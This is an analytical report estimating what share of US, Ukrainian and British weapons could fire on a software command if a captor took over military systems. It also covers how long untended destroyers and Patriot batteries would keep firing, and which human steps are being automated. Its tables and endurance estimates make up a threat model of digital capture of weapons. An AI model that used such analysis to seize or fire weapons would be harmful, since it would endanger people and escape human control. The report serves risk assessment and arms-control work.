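Physical preparation still matters for nuclear weapons, even though people have to act in any case, because it affects how many people must act and for how long. Launching a silo missile takes a chain of officers who are already on duty. Using a Chinese warhead stored in the Qinling mountains would normally also take storage staff, transport units and a missile brigade, any of whom could notice that something was wrong or refuse.

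All this describes how launch systems are meant to work, and outsiders can't inspect them. The American arrangements are the best known. Much less is public about who must act to launch Russian weapons, including through Perimeter, a Soviet-built backup for passing on launch orders if an attack destroys the leadership. China told other governments in April 2026 that its nuclear command is "highly centralized" and that its forces strictly carry out the Central Military Commission's orders. This leaves unclear how many people must act on those orders.

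### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons as they adopt AI. At a meeting in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it policy that the use of AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in a national report in May 2026.

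Biden and Xi's statement concerns the decision, so a system in which a president decided and software did everything else would arguably satisfy it. That system would not satisfy the principle in the American law, which concerns the people who carry out the decision. On digital capture, the law's wording is more useful because it protects the steps between an order and a launch.

Neither the leaders' statement nor the passage in the defence act is very strong. The statement is political, the passage sets out a policy without banning anything, and neither commits Russia. The UN General Assembly has also adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, but its resolutions don't bind governments as a treaty does.

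The wording of the two commitments also does not rule out AI in the early-warning systems that tell leaders an attack is under way. A leader could then order a launch, and other people could carry it out, because of a false alarm from software. The Arms Control Association wrote in August 2026 that nuclear-armed states were rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations. Kristensen and Korda assume that so far it mostly does support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring the forces. They do not count launch authority, targeting or crisis advice among its main uses, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

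## What share of an arsenal can fire on a software command?

Roughly 3% to 16% of major US weapons can fire on a software command if every missile tube on a warship counts as a separate weapon, or 2.5% to 4% if each warship counts as one weapon. The share is zero if a weapon must also get from storage to its target without people handling it. These figures are this report's own estimates, and they depend as much on how the weapons are counted as on how they work.

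Nuclear warheads were easier to count because a warhead is one weapon wherever it is. A whole arsenal has no such natural unit, because it includes tanks that carry dozens of shells, tubes that hold one missile each and drones that fly once.

### Platforms, rounds or strikes

The share depends on what is counted. An imaginary force might have one destroyer with 96 loaded launch cells and 100 Abrams tanks carrying about 40 shells each. If each platform counts as one weapon, the force has 101 weapons, all of them crewed, so the share that can fire without anyone beside it is 0%. If each launch cell and each tank counts as one weapon, the share is 96 out of 196, or 49%. If each round counts separately, it is 96 out of about 4,096, or about 2% (all own arithmetic).

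Another way to measure the share is to count strikes delivered, which leaves out weapons that stayed in warehouses. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran in the 39 days before the ceasefire. It also cites a press report that they fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, which are long-range cruise missiles that ships and submarines launch from tubes. If every Tomahawk hit a different target, they account for about 8% of the targets (own arithmetic). The true figure is probably lower, because some targets take several missiles. Most of the other strikes probably used bombs and missiles that ground crews had loaded onto aircraft by hand.

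The most useful available count for assessing digital capture is the number of launchers and platforms that could respond to a command at a given moment. A count of strikes delivered is less useful because it reflects how people chose to use an arsenal in one war, and a captor might choose differently. A count of loaded rounds would be more useful, but governments rarely publish one.

### The claim that 40% of US aircraft were drones

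An old statistic shows how badly a count can mislead. The Week's *The mechanized future of warfare* states that about 40% of the US aerial fleet "consists of unmanned combat drones", but gives no source and no breakdown by type of drone. The article seems to date from the early 2010s, since it describes the military as still testing a robotic mule.

The Week's 40% figure could be right, but the word "combat" is almost certainly wrong. The US military has 13,032 aircraft, according to a FlightGlobal count repeated in World War Wings' *The World’s Largest Air Forces in 2026*. If nearly all of those have crews and the fleet was about the same size when The Week was writing, it would take about 8,700 drones to make up 40% of the total (own arithmetic). But the Air Force reported flying 60 Reaper patrols a day, which take only about 240 aircraft. Even five times that many large armed drones would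 account for only 1,200 of the 8,700.

The rest, more than four-fifths on these assumptions, would have been mainly small unarmed reconnaissance drones. The best known was the Raven, a camera plane that weighs about 2 kilograms and that a soldier launches by hand. An inventory counts a Raven as one aircraft, just like a B-52, even though the Raven carries no weapons.

The count of crewed aircraft has the same problem, since many of them carry no weapons either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2025 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2025) counts 5,003 Air Force aircraft in September 2024, including 1,026 trainers. The Week also mentions more than 6,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it describes them as hauling gear, climbing over obstacles and scouting. It also reports that the Air Force was training more drone operators than bomber or fighter pilots, which suggests that the drones still needed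 people to operate them.

Around 40% of aircraft might have nobody on board, but that figure is almost no help in estimating how many weapons software could fire.

### The method

The estimate divides the arsenal into classes and gives each class three numbers:

- *n* is the number of weapons held.
- *a* is 1 if a readied weapon of that class needs nobody at it to fire, and 0 if it needs someone.
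- *r* is the fraction of the class that is readied at a given moment.

The share is then:

**share = sum of (n × a × r) ÷ sum of n**

For example, the United States has about 528 launchers for its Patriot and THAAD air defence missiles. Nobody has to stand at the launcher when it fires, so *a* is 1. If 10% of the launchers are loaded, in position and switched on, the class adds about 53 weapons (528 × 1 × 0.1) to the numerator and 528 to the denominator.

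"At it" is a narrow condition. A missile in a destroyer's launch cell gets a 1 because none of the ship's crew of about 300 has to touch the cell. A silo missile also gets a 1, although officers miles away must still act by hand before it can launch. Submarine missiles get a 0 because the crew has to bring the boat to the right depth and prepare the missiles. A piloted aircraft gets a 0 even in the air.

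The formula also gives every weapon equal weight, so a nuclear missile counts the same as a light armoured vehicle. The result is therefore a share of the number of weapons, not of their destructive power.

### The United States, class by class

The figures for *n* come mostly from public inventories. The values of *a* follow from how each weapon works, as described in earlier sections, and nearly all the values of *r* are guesses. The low column is for a quiet day in peacetime, and the high column is for a crisis with much of the force deployed.

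| Class | *n* | *a* | *r*, low | *r*, high | Could fire, low | Could fire, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed combat aircraft | 3,000 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Apache attack helicopters | 750 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Abrams tanks | 2,640 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley and Stryker armoured vehicles | 9,000 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| M109A7 howitzers and HIMARS rocket launchers | 668 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
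| Missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines | 896 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Launch cells on destroyers and cruisers | 8,500 | 1 | 5% | 40% | 425 | 3,400 |
| Patriot and THAAD launchers | 528 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 53 | 264 |
| Minuteman III missiles in silos | 400 | 1 | 95% | 100% | 380 | 400 |
| Reaper drones | 240 | 1 | 5% | 25% | 12 | 60 |
| NMESIS launchers | 12 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **26,634** | | | | **870** | **4,130** |
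| **Share** | | | | | **3.3%** | **15.5%** |

The aircraft total comes from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), whose yearly *Military Balance* is a standard inventory of the world's armed forces. www1.ru's *US outpaces Russia in combat aircraft by almost 2.5 times* (2026) reports the institute's count as 2,444 for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and close to 3,000 with the National Guard. This is a second-hand account on a Russian website, but the number is plausible, since the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists 830 F-16s, 526 F-35As and 139 bombers in the Air Force alone.

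A stricter definition would give far fewer aircraft. US law requires the Air Force to keep at least 1,145 "combat-coded" fighters, meaning those assigned to units for wartime missions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure*. Other fighters are used for training or testing, or are spares. The choice of definition barely affects the result here, because *a* is 0 for all of these aircraft, so they only add to the denominator.

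Most of the Army figures are Beaver's estimates in *U.S. Army* (2026), a chapter of the Heritage index. His 2,640 Abrams tanks match the IISS number in www1.ru's *Russia built 1.3 times more tanks than the US* (2026), though one may have copied the other. He lists 15 Patriot battalions but doesn't count their launchers, so the table uses an older total of about 480. He lists seven batteries of THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot, while CSIS lists eight. Eight batteries with six launchers each make 48 launchers.

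Naval News' *U.S. Navy Comments on Future VLS Cell Count* gives 1,464 launch cells on 12 cruisers and 616 on four submarines that carry cruise missiles, as of autumn 2024. The other 280 submarine tubes are for nuclear missiles. Destroyers have 90 to 96 cells each, or about 7,000 in total for the 75 destroyers assumed in the table. The total of 8,500 is rounded and probably a little high because the Navy is retiring its cruisers. Without any cruisers, the high result would drop from 15.5% to about 14% (own arithmetic).

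The Reaper figure is the number of aircraft needed for 60 patrols, not the number in inventory. If the Air Force flew all 60 patrols, one in four of those Reapers would be in the air at any time, which gives the high value of 25%. The count of 12 NMESIS launchers assumes that the Okinawa regiment received all six of its planned launchers.

Several classes are missing, including towed howitzers, shoulder-fired missiles, attack submarines, the Phalanx guns on warships, the Army's two batteries of Typhon missile launchers, and small attack drones such as LUCAS. CSIS reports that the United States used some LUCAS drones in the Iran war but didn't have enough to match Iran's salvos.

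Leaving out the small drones probably makes the share too high. If the United States had 10,000 of them in boxes, they would add 10,000 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, because people would have to unpack and prepare each one. The high result would then fall from 15.5% to about 11% (own arithmetic). An army that buys uncrewed weapons faster than it readies them therefore lowers the share of its arsenal that software could fire.

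### What moves the result

The readiness of the launch cells affects the result more than any other input. Raising it from 5% to 40% adds nearly 3,000 weapons, or 11 percentage points. Moving all the other inputs from their low to their high values changes the result by only about one point (own arithmetic).

*r* is the product of three guesses: the share of ships that are at sea or at least have their combat systems running, the share of their cells that hold a missile, and the share of launchers in a mode where a signal is enough to fire them. The low value assumes 25%, 80% and 25%, which gives 5%. The high value assumes 50%, 90% and 90%, which gives about 40%.

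The guess about the launcher's mode is the weakest of these. If a captor could switch the mode from a console, launchers that a crew had left in a safe mode would also count. The low value for the cells would then rise from 5% to 20%, and the low result for the whole arsenal from 3.3% to about 8%. Both figures would stay the same if a sailor had to turn a switch by hand to change the mode.

A few of the zeros in the *a* column are also debatable. Some fighter models might be partly usable in the air, as the Gripen tests suggest. If 5% of the 3,000 combat aircraft were flying, and software could fully control all of those, they would add 0.6 points. American submarines had missiles in 220 of their 280 nuclear launchers in September 2022, according to treaty data in a Congressional Research Service table. Assuming, very generously, that all 220 could fire without their crews would add 0.8 points.

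Removing the silo missiles from the numerator, because they need launch officers, lowers the range to between 1.8% and 14%, with a bigger effect at the low end.

The choice of what to count as a weapon can matter even more than these factors. *U.S. Navy* (Sadler, 2026) puts the fleet at 287 warships. If each ship counts as one crewed weapon, its cells or submarine tubes are no longer counted separately, and the range becomes 2.5% to 4%. If the 9,000 Bradleys and Strykers don't count as major weapons, the range becomes 5% to 23%. Counting one rifle for each of the Army's 448,000 active-duty soldiers, a figure from Beaver, brings even the high result below 1% (all percentages are this report's own arithmetic).

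So a headline such as "15% of the US arsenal can fire by itself" would be nearly as misleading as the 40% claim without an explanation of what was counted. The absolute numbers are more robust. By these guesses, between several hundred and about 4,000 weapons could respond to a signal with nobody beside them, and most of the weapons in the higher estimate are on warships.

Many of the missiles on those warships can't attack targets on land. CSIS estimates that 10–50% of the cells on destroyers and cruisers typically hold Tomahawks, but the exact number is classified. At that rate, 43 to 1,700 of the cells that could fire hold Tomahawks. Most of the others hold interceptors, although one type, the SM-6, can also hit ships. If only Tomahawks, silo missiles, Reapers and NMESIS launchers count as able to attack, the share of the whole arsenal that can fire on a software command is between 1.6%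 and 8% (own arithmetic).

### Which inputs are secret

Anyone with access to the Navy's records could quickly replace most of the guesses with actual figures. US missile inventories are classified, so CSIS estimated them from budget documents. It added up deliveries since fiscal year 2005, took off 5% for training and tests, and subtracted what US forces had reportedly fired or given away. The result is an estimate of how many missiles the country owns, but it doesn't show how many are loaded in launch tubes.

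The number of missiles in stock sets an upper limit on *r*, and that limit has fallen. CSIS estimates that US forces may have used more than half of the prewar inventory of four important types of missile against Iran. The 48 THAAD launchers have room for 384 interceptors, but the Army fired more than 150 in the Twelve-Day War of 2025 and had received no new ones since August 2023, so some launchers may be empty. The next section covers how long refilling them would take.

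THAAD also provides the only real evidence of how ready ground-based air defences are. At least two of the eight batteries, or 25%, were deployed in Guam and South Korea before the war, and several more went to the Middle East for it. That fits a readiness range of 10% to 50%, but a deployed battery isn't necessarily loaded and switched on.

Other figures have become harder to find. The Air Force withheld its aircraft's mission-capable rates (the share of time they are fit to fly) from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2026). Official data on deployed nuclear missiles ended when New START expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's last detailed count, for September 2022, listed 396 deployed Minuteman missiles. That is 99% of the current 400, which makes the silo row's *r* the best supported in the table. A missile in a silo may still be out of order,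 however.

Similar published figures measure different things from this estimate. The Week's 40% covers uncrewed aircraft, and CSIS's 80% for Ukraine covers missions flown by drones. The closest figure is Kristensen and Korda's estimate of nuclear warheads on high alert, which is about 22% of the roughly 9,745 warheads in the world's military stockpiles (own arithmetic). But it includes warheads on submarine missiles, which need a crew to launch them.

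### From storage to target with no hands at all

The table shows what each weapon can do after people have prepared it. In a stricter test, the weapon starts in the depot and passes only if machines can do every physical step needed to get it to its target.

No class of weapon in the table can fire on a software command alone, because people have to load, fuel or arm every one of these weapons first. The same is true of Shaheds, the Operation Spiderweb drones and Ukraine's armed ground robots.

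The silo missile comes closest because it is kept where it launches. If the silo counts as storage, the missile needs no further moving or loading and passes on mechanics alone. That would be 400 weapons, or 1.5% of the total in the table (own arithmetic). But a silo seems closer to a loaded launcher than to a depot, since crews carried the missile there, lowered it in and attached the warhead, and they come back to maintain it.

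The strict result is therefore zero for the United States, and probably for every other country. Digital capture could still do harm, because a captor wouldn't need to start at the depot, but the captor could fire only weapons that people had already prepared.

### Ukraine: most of the strikes, few readied weapons

In Ukraine, unlike in the United States, drones fly most strike missions, so most strikes already depend on signals that software could in principle send. But each FPV drone needs a human team, and it is ready only for the short time between arming and take-off.

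Under the formula, the number of drones readied at any moment rises with the time each one waits to launch. If 200,000 drones are used a month, the low end of Ukraine's use, and each sits armed and powered at its launch point for one of the month's roughly 720 hours, about 280 would be readied at any moment, or 0.14% of the month's supply. If each waited three hours, it would be about 830, or 0.4% (own arithmetic; the waiting times are guesses).

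The drones that do most of the killing in Ukraine have a far lower *r* than the Minuteman missile, which has never been fired in war. Drone teams compensate by preparing new drones all day. A captor who took over the drones' control links could misuse a few hundred at once, but would then need the same teams to set out more.

By contrast, an army that kept thousands of Shahed-type drones loaded on launchers could push up its share quickly, without any advance in AI.

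### Britain's 7,900 uncrewed systems

British forces received nearly 7,900 uncrewed systems in the 18 months after July 2024, according to Airforce Technology. Britain has only a few hundred tanks and fighter jets, so someone counting platforms might conclude that its armed forces had become mostly robotic in that time.

The government won't say what the systems are. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, has told Parliament that a detailed breakdown could help an adversary piece together information about British forces. He was asked to split the total into reconnaissance, cargo, FPV and long-range attack drones, which is almost exactly what the formula would need. His answer, *Uncrewed Systems* (Pollard, 2026), gave only an overall figure of more than 8,000.

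It also reported that the ministry had spent more than £450 million on drones for British forces, including over £300 million on research and development. If the remaining £150 million or so paid for all 8,000 systems, they cost under £20,000 each on average (own arithmetic). The spending and the deliveries may not cover the same period, but an average that low suggests that most of the systems are small. Some aren't weapons. The Army's Project TIQUILA, for example, supplies small fixed-wing drones and quadcopters for surveillance and reconnaissance.

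Even the total is uncertain. In February 2026, Pollard (2026), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, put deliveries since July 2024 at nearly 10,000. Two months later, he put deliveries since the same date at over 8,000. Both can be true, but it is odd for a running total to get smaller. In December 2025, Pollard (2025), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, had said that only about 1,500 arrived in the previous year. If that is right, either most of the 7,900 arrived in the few months before and after that year, or the answers cover different things.

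The opposition counted orders instead. According to Westminster Brief, the shadow defence secretary, citing the government's own written answer, told the Commons that the government had ordered only three drones for British forces in its first financial year. The ministry's figure of several thousand counted deliveries, some of which may have come from earlier orders, so both figures could be accurate.

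When calculating the share that could fire on command, *a* is 0 for every unarmed drone and *r* is close to 0 for any attack drone still in its box, so Britain's 7,900 systems might add almost nothing to the numerator. Over roughly the same period, Britain sent about 95,000 drones to Ukraine, where teams of soldiers would have had to prepare each one for flight.

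## How long could weapons keep firing before people had to reload and repair them?

The estimate that 3% to 16% of major US weapons could fire on a software command applies to a single moment. The share would fall once the weapons started firing, or if they sat unattended. By this report's estimate, a destroyer or an air defence battery left without people could fire everything it had loaded within an hour. If they held their fire, the battery would probably lose power within about a day and the ship within days.

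How long weapons can keep firing depends on how many munitions are in their magazines. In *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, an article for the Center for International Maritime Security, Keating expects a war in the western Pacific to depend on keeping up fire over vast distances "with finite magazines and vulnerable logistics". He wants the United States to combine large numbers of cheap long-range drones with a smaller stock of precision missiles. That would give commanders more to fire, but people would also have to prepare the drones.

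### From 20 seconds of fire to 96 missiles

Phalanx, the last-defence gun on US warships, runs out fastest. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), an official fact sheet, lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and 3,000 at small boats, so a full magazine lasts about 20 seconds against the former and 31 seconds against the latter. A typical two-second burst at the higher rate uses 150 rounds, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS costs $3,500 per second in ammo to fire*, so a full magazine is enough for ten bursts (own arithmetic).

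Sailors reload Phalanx by feeding belts of ammunition into a drum under the gun. NavWeaps, an enthusiasts' website, lists a reload time of 10 to 30 minutes for the oldest version. Later versions use a loading cart, which is presumably quicker, but the Navy doesn't appear to publish a time. Lookout Newspaper's *Operation Active Endeavour, HMCS Charlottetown* describes the same job on a Canadian frigate. Two people prepared the ammunition in a compartment below the gun and sent it up by cable and pulley. Others on the hangar roof fed in the belts and laid out the ones that came out, which suggests a team of at least four.

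For safety, the Canadians kept dummy rounds in the gun and swapped them for live ones only when preparing it for action, so they were not replacing spent ammunition. A captor who switched on a Phalanx with the dummy rounds still loaded would have no live ammunition to fire.

A Patriot launcher carries four canisters, which together hold four of the older PAC-2 interceptors or, if the Army has modified the launcher, 16 of the smaller PAC-3s, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Five soldiers reload it: one operates a crane, one guides the operator with signals, two steady the canister with ropes, and one watches for safety. *Deployed PATRIOT reload crew certifiably ready* reports that one crew replaced all four canisters in 53 minutes, within the one-hour limit, during a test at an air base that was not under fire. The crew also depends on a single specialised truck, and another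 article from U.S. Air Forces Central describes soldiers who had to borrow a rival unit's truck when their own broke down.

HIMARS, the Army's truck-mounted rocket launcher, holds six rockets or one larger ATACMS missile. A description hosted by the Federation of American Scientists calls it "self-loading" and lists a crew of three. The launcher has its own crane, so the crew can load a new pod of rockets without a separate loading vehicle. Lockheed Martin's *M270A2 and HIMARS launchers offer mobility with flexibility* says reloading takes "a matter of minutes". Pitchline's *Why Moscow hates HIMARS* says four to five minutes, which is plausible but comes from an anonymous repost. Both figures presumably exclude the time people need to bring a full pod to the launcher.

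A destroyer has by far the largest magazine of the four, with 90 or 96 launch cells, and is the slowest to reload. Workers in port use a crane to lower the canisters in one at a time. The Navy doesn't appear to publish the size of the team or the time for a complete reload. If each canister took 20 to 60 minutes, including removal of the used one, 96 cells would take 32 to 96 hours of continuous work (own arithmetic, from guessed times). Sailing to a port 2,000 nautical miles away at 20 knots would add just over four days.

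### The 2024 trial of reloading at sea

The Navy wants to avoid that journey by reloading ships at sea. On 11 October 2024, off San Diego, the cruiser USS Chosin sailed alongside a supply ship, USNS Washington Chambers, while sailors loaded a canister into one of the cruiser's cells. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System* (2024) describes the method. The supply ship sent the canister across on cables, as supply ships already do with food and fuel. Sailors on the Chosin then used a hydraulic device called TRAM to move the canister along rails on top of the launcher, tilt it upright and lower it into the cell. The ships were about 200 feet apart, according to DVIDS's *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System with TRAM* (2024). Engineers had tried the device on land that July.

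The ship's motion is the main difficulty in reloading missile cells at sea. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Trials At-Sea Missile Cell Reloading for First Time in Years* (2024) describes the job as a fairly simple crane hoist in port, but one that took years of research to solve in a rolling sea. The trial took place in calm conditions.

*U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test* (Naval News, 2024) reports that sailors loaded a single cell. The canister was empty, so they did not have to handle the weight of a missile or the danger of a live one. The Navy's account omits how long the loading took and whether anyone first practised removing a used canister. Even at half an hour per canister, refilling 96 cells would require two ships to match course and speed for two days (own arithmetic).

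Carlos Del Toro, then Secretary of the Navy, said the service would begin fielding TRAM in two to three years, which means late 2026 or 2027. If it works as planned, destroyers will be able to return to combat much sooner. It would do little for a captor, because it requires crews on two ships. The next section discusses robots that could take over such work.

### Aircraft that need mechanics between flights

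Aircraft go back to a base to reload, and many need repairs when they get there. In early 2022, the office that runs the F-35 programme told Defense Daily that mechanics did 4.79 hours of work on the Air Force's F-35A for each hour it flew. The figures were 7.48 for the Marine Corps' F-35B and 7.55 for the Navy's F-35C. At those rates, a two-hour flight would require about 10 to 15 hours of work, shared among several people (own arithmetic).

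These are the best figures available, but they may be too low. They were well under the nine-hour requirement when fewer than 60% of the jets were fit to fly. *Defense Daily* noted that omitting heavy depot work would make the figure look artificially good, and the programme office did not explain the discrepancy.

Breakdowns are also frequent. The F-35A averaged 10.5 flying hours between critical failures in 2023, against a target of 20, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Struggled With Reliability, Maintainability, Availability in 2023*. At that rate, a jet flying four hours a day would, on average, have a critical failure on its third day (own arithmetic).

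The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) that the jets' mission-capable rate fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. This rate is the share of time the jets can fly and do at least one of their missions. The share of time they could do all of their missions fell from 38% to 25%. In a fleet of just over 800, the 2025 rates mean about 350 jets are usable on an average day, including about 200 that can do all of their missions (own arithmetic). The true numbers are probably lower, because the rates count only aircraft that are with their units.

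The causes are mostly physical, such as missing spare parts, slow depots and corrosion. But Air Force officials blamed part of the 2025 drop on new jets that the programme had accepted before their software was ready.

The programme wants an extra $13.7 billion through 2031 to raise the mission-capable rate to 80% by 2030. But the Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*, published in July 2026, projects that in 2040 the average Air Force fighter will be available 45% of the time and the average Navy or Marine Corps fighter 35%, even though the fleet will be younger. The reason is that stealthy jets are harder to maintain. The budget office's 2025 work, quoted by Reason, found that a seven-year-old F-35A was available about as often as a 36-year-old F-16, so newer aircraft don't necessarily need less human help.

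All these rates come from fleets with thousands of mechanics. Without mechanics, an armed jet already in the air could make at most one attack flight. Its mission-capable rate would not matter after that, because even if it landed safely, nobody would refuel or rearm it.

### Fuel, power and cooling

Ground-based air defence runs on diesel. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a US Army history page, describes a battery of five to eight launchers with a radar, a control station, a power plant, and trucks for reloading and maintenance. The power plant has two 150-kilowatt generators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PATRIOT Air and Missile Defense System for Ukraine*. An older US Army manual lists a separate 15-kilowatt generator with a 15-gallon (57-litre) tank for each launcher.

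A diesel generator typically burns about 0.3 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a launcher's tank would last about 12 hours at full load and perhaps a day at half load. One of the big generators would use more than 1,000 litres a day at full load (all own estimates). Someone has to keep bringing fuel, or the radar and launchers shut down with missiles still unfired. A permanent site connected to the electricity grid might not need these deliveries.

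A warship makes its own electricity and carries enough fuel to cross an ocean, so fuel is unlikely to be the first problem, but cooling could be. Phalanx draws 18 kilowatts while searching and 70 while tracking a target, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), and NavWeaps lists 20 gallons of seawater a minute for cooling. The ship's main radar needs far more power and its own cooling. If a pump stopped or a filter clogged, the electronics would have to shut down or risk overheating, and the missiles would lose the radar that finds their targets.

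Batteries matter most for small drones, which lose charge while they wait. A missile's battery usually stays inactive until launch, so the missile can sit in its canister for years and still work.

### A destroyer and a Patriot battery with nobody left

Suppose a destroyer at sea has a missile in each of its 96 cells, a Patriot battery has six full launchers, and all the missiles work. Everything is switched on and in a mode where a signal is enough to fire. Then everyone leaves at once, nobody interferes, and no fuel or ammunition arrives.

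The missile counts in the table are this report's own calculations. The battery's count is given as a range because each launcher can hold either 4 PAC-2s or 16 PAC-3s. The destroyer's later figures are averages based on a guess that the chance it still has power and cooling is 30% to 80% after a day and at most 5% after a month.

| Time since the people left | Destroyer | Patriot battery |
|---|---|---|
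| First hour | 96 | 24 to 96 |
| After a day, if none had fired | 29 to 77 | 0 |
| After a month, if none had fired | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| After a day or a month, if all had fired | 0 | 0 |

Together they could fire 120 to 192 missiles in the first hour. Firing 96 missiles in an hour means launching one about every 37 seconds, which the launchers could probably manage if the software had targets for them. The ship could also fire about 20 rounds from its main gun and ten bursts from Phalanx.

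The destroyer's figure after a day is the least certain in the table, because no navy seems to have published what happens when a crew of 300 leaves a running warship. The figure is also an average, and the ship would probably have either nearly all of its missiles available or none. The battery's figure of zero is more certain because it follows from the size of a fuel tank, but grid power could keep some of the battery's missiles available for longer.

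Assuming that every weapon starts in the right mode is also generous. The frigate USS Stark's Phalanx was on standby in 1987 when Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors, according to NavWeaps.

If reload crews worked in shifts and refilled one launcher an hour, they could load another 96 PAC-2s or 384 PAC-3s into the battery in a day, giving it five times as many shots in total as it would have untended (own arithmetic). The destroyer's crew could not reload within a day because they would have to sail to port, but they could probably return with a full load within a month.

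However, those 384 PAC-3s are more than twice the number of Patriot interceptors the United States received in all of fiscal year 2026.

### The interceptors used against Iran

The 2026 war with Iran shows how quickly a fully staffed force can use up its missiles. CSIS estimates that US forces fired about 65% of their Patriot interceptors and have fewer than 1,000 left, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles creating readiness challenges experts say* (2026). Stocks of THAAD interceptors fell by about 38%, to between 234 and 278.

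If the figure of 1,000 covers every type of Patriot interceptor, it comes to about two for each of the Army's roughly 480 launchers. Crews can reload launchers only while stored missiles last, and 1,000 would fill 250 launchers with four missiles each, or about 60 with 16 each (own arithmetic).

Replacing the missiles will take years. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) cites CSIS figures of 172 Patriot interceptors delivered in fiscal year 2026 and more than 1,000 fired in the war. Replacing 1,000 at that delivery rate would take nearly six years (own arithmetic). CSIS expects stocks to recover in 2029 if the war doesn't resume, so it must be counting on much faster production. But in a later CSIS analysis, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park reports that fighting has resumed and reduced the stocks further, though Iran has been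 launching fewer missiles than before the ceasefire.

Stocks of offensive missiles also fell. Small Wars Journal's *Magazine depth* (2026) reports an estimate by the Payne Institute for Public Policy that US forces used more than 6,000 munitions of all kinds in the first 16 days. These included nearly 46% of the stocks of two types of long-range missile that HIMARS fires. At that rate, those stocks would have run out after about 35 days (own arithmetic).

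The figures for ships are less reliable. Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026), a second-hand account of an earlier CSIS report, says US forces fired 250 of 410 SM-3s and 370 of 1,160 SM-6s, both of which destroyers carry. It also says they fired 290 of 360 THAAD interceptors. That would leave 70, far fewer than the CSIS estimate that Army Times reported in July, so the article's counts of naval missiles fired may also be too high. Even so, it is probably optimistic to assume that a destroyer would have the right missile in all 96 cells after this war.

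The shortage did not stop American launchers from firing. Park judges the air defence campaign largely successful, and Iranian attacks did not reduce US and coalition operations. The shortage is a greater risk for the next war, particularly one against China. A captor working without people would run short much sooner, because it could fire only the missiles already in the launchers, however many were left in the depots. A later section covers whether that first salvo might be enough.

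### Weapons that can wait

Mines are the main exception. A sea mine lies on the seabed or floats on a tether until its sensors detect a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure. The sensors use very little power, so the mine can wait for months or years. A simple landmine that goes off under a person's weight needs no power, and such mines still kill people decades after soldiers laid them.

People have to put mines in place, and each one explodes only once. Most aren't connected to a network, so someone who took control of military software couldn't aim them or set them off. Some newer landmines stop working when their batteries run down, which armies want because it makes the mines less dangerous to civilians later.

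A missile in a silo can also stay ready to launch for years, as long as the silo has electricity and maintenance crews keep visiting. How long it would stay ready without them isn't public.

My guess is that a truck loaded with Shahed-type drones might stay ready to launch for weeks if the fuel keeps and the launch electronics have power. Unlike mines, the drones could then reach distant targets, if the launch order can arrive electronically.

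## Which human steps are being automated, and how fast?

Software already does much of the flying of small drones and much of the target recognition. Fewer weapons can drive or sail themselves, though the US Army wants more by fiscal year 2028. People still do nearly all the loading, fuelling, arming and repair, except where a machine handles one type of ammunition in a fixed place. The Trump administration has requested about $54 billion for autonomous warfare in a single year, but Congress had not approved it by early December 2026.

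| Step | Leading example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating and recognising targets | AI modules on small drones in Ukraine | In service, usually with a pilot |
| Flying combat missions beside fighters | The YFQ-44A, an American drone | Test |
| Driving a launcher | The Marines' NMESIS | In service in small numbers |
| Sailing a warship | Ships from start-ups such as Blue Water Autonomy | In development |
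| Carrying supplies | Ground robots in Ukraine | In service |
| Loading | Autoloaders in tanks and howitzers | In service, until the rack is empty |
| Fuelling, arming and repair | No robot named in the US plans below | Done by hand |

### Flying and finding targets

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He cites a CSIS estimate that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although their precision remains low.

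If that estimate is right, the software also cuts the physical work of fitting batteries and explosives by at least 70% for each drone that arrives (own arithmetic). A team used to prepare five to ten drones per arrival and would now need fewer than two, though someone still has to prepare each one.

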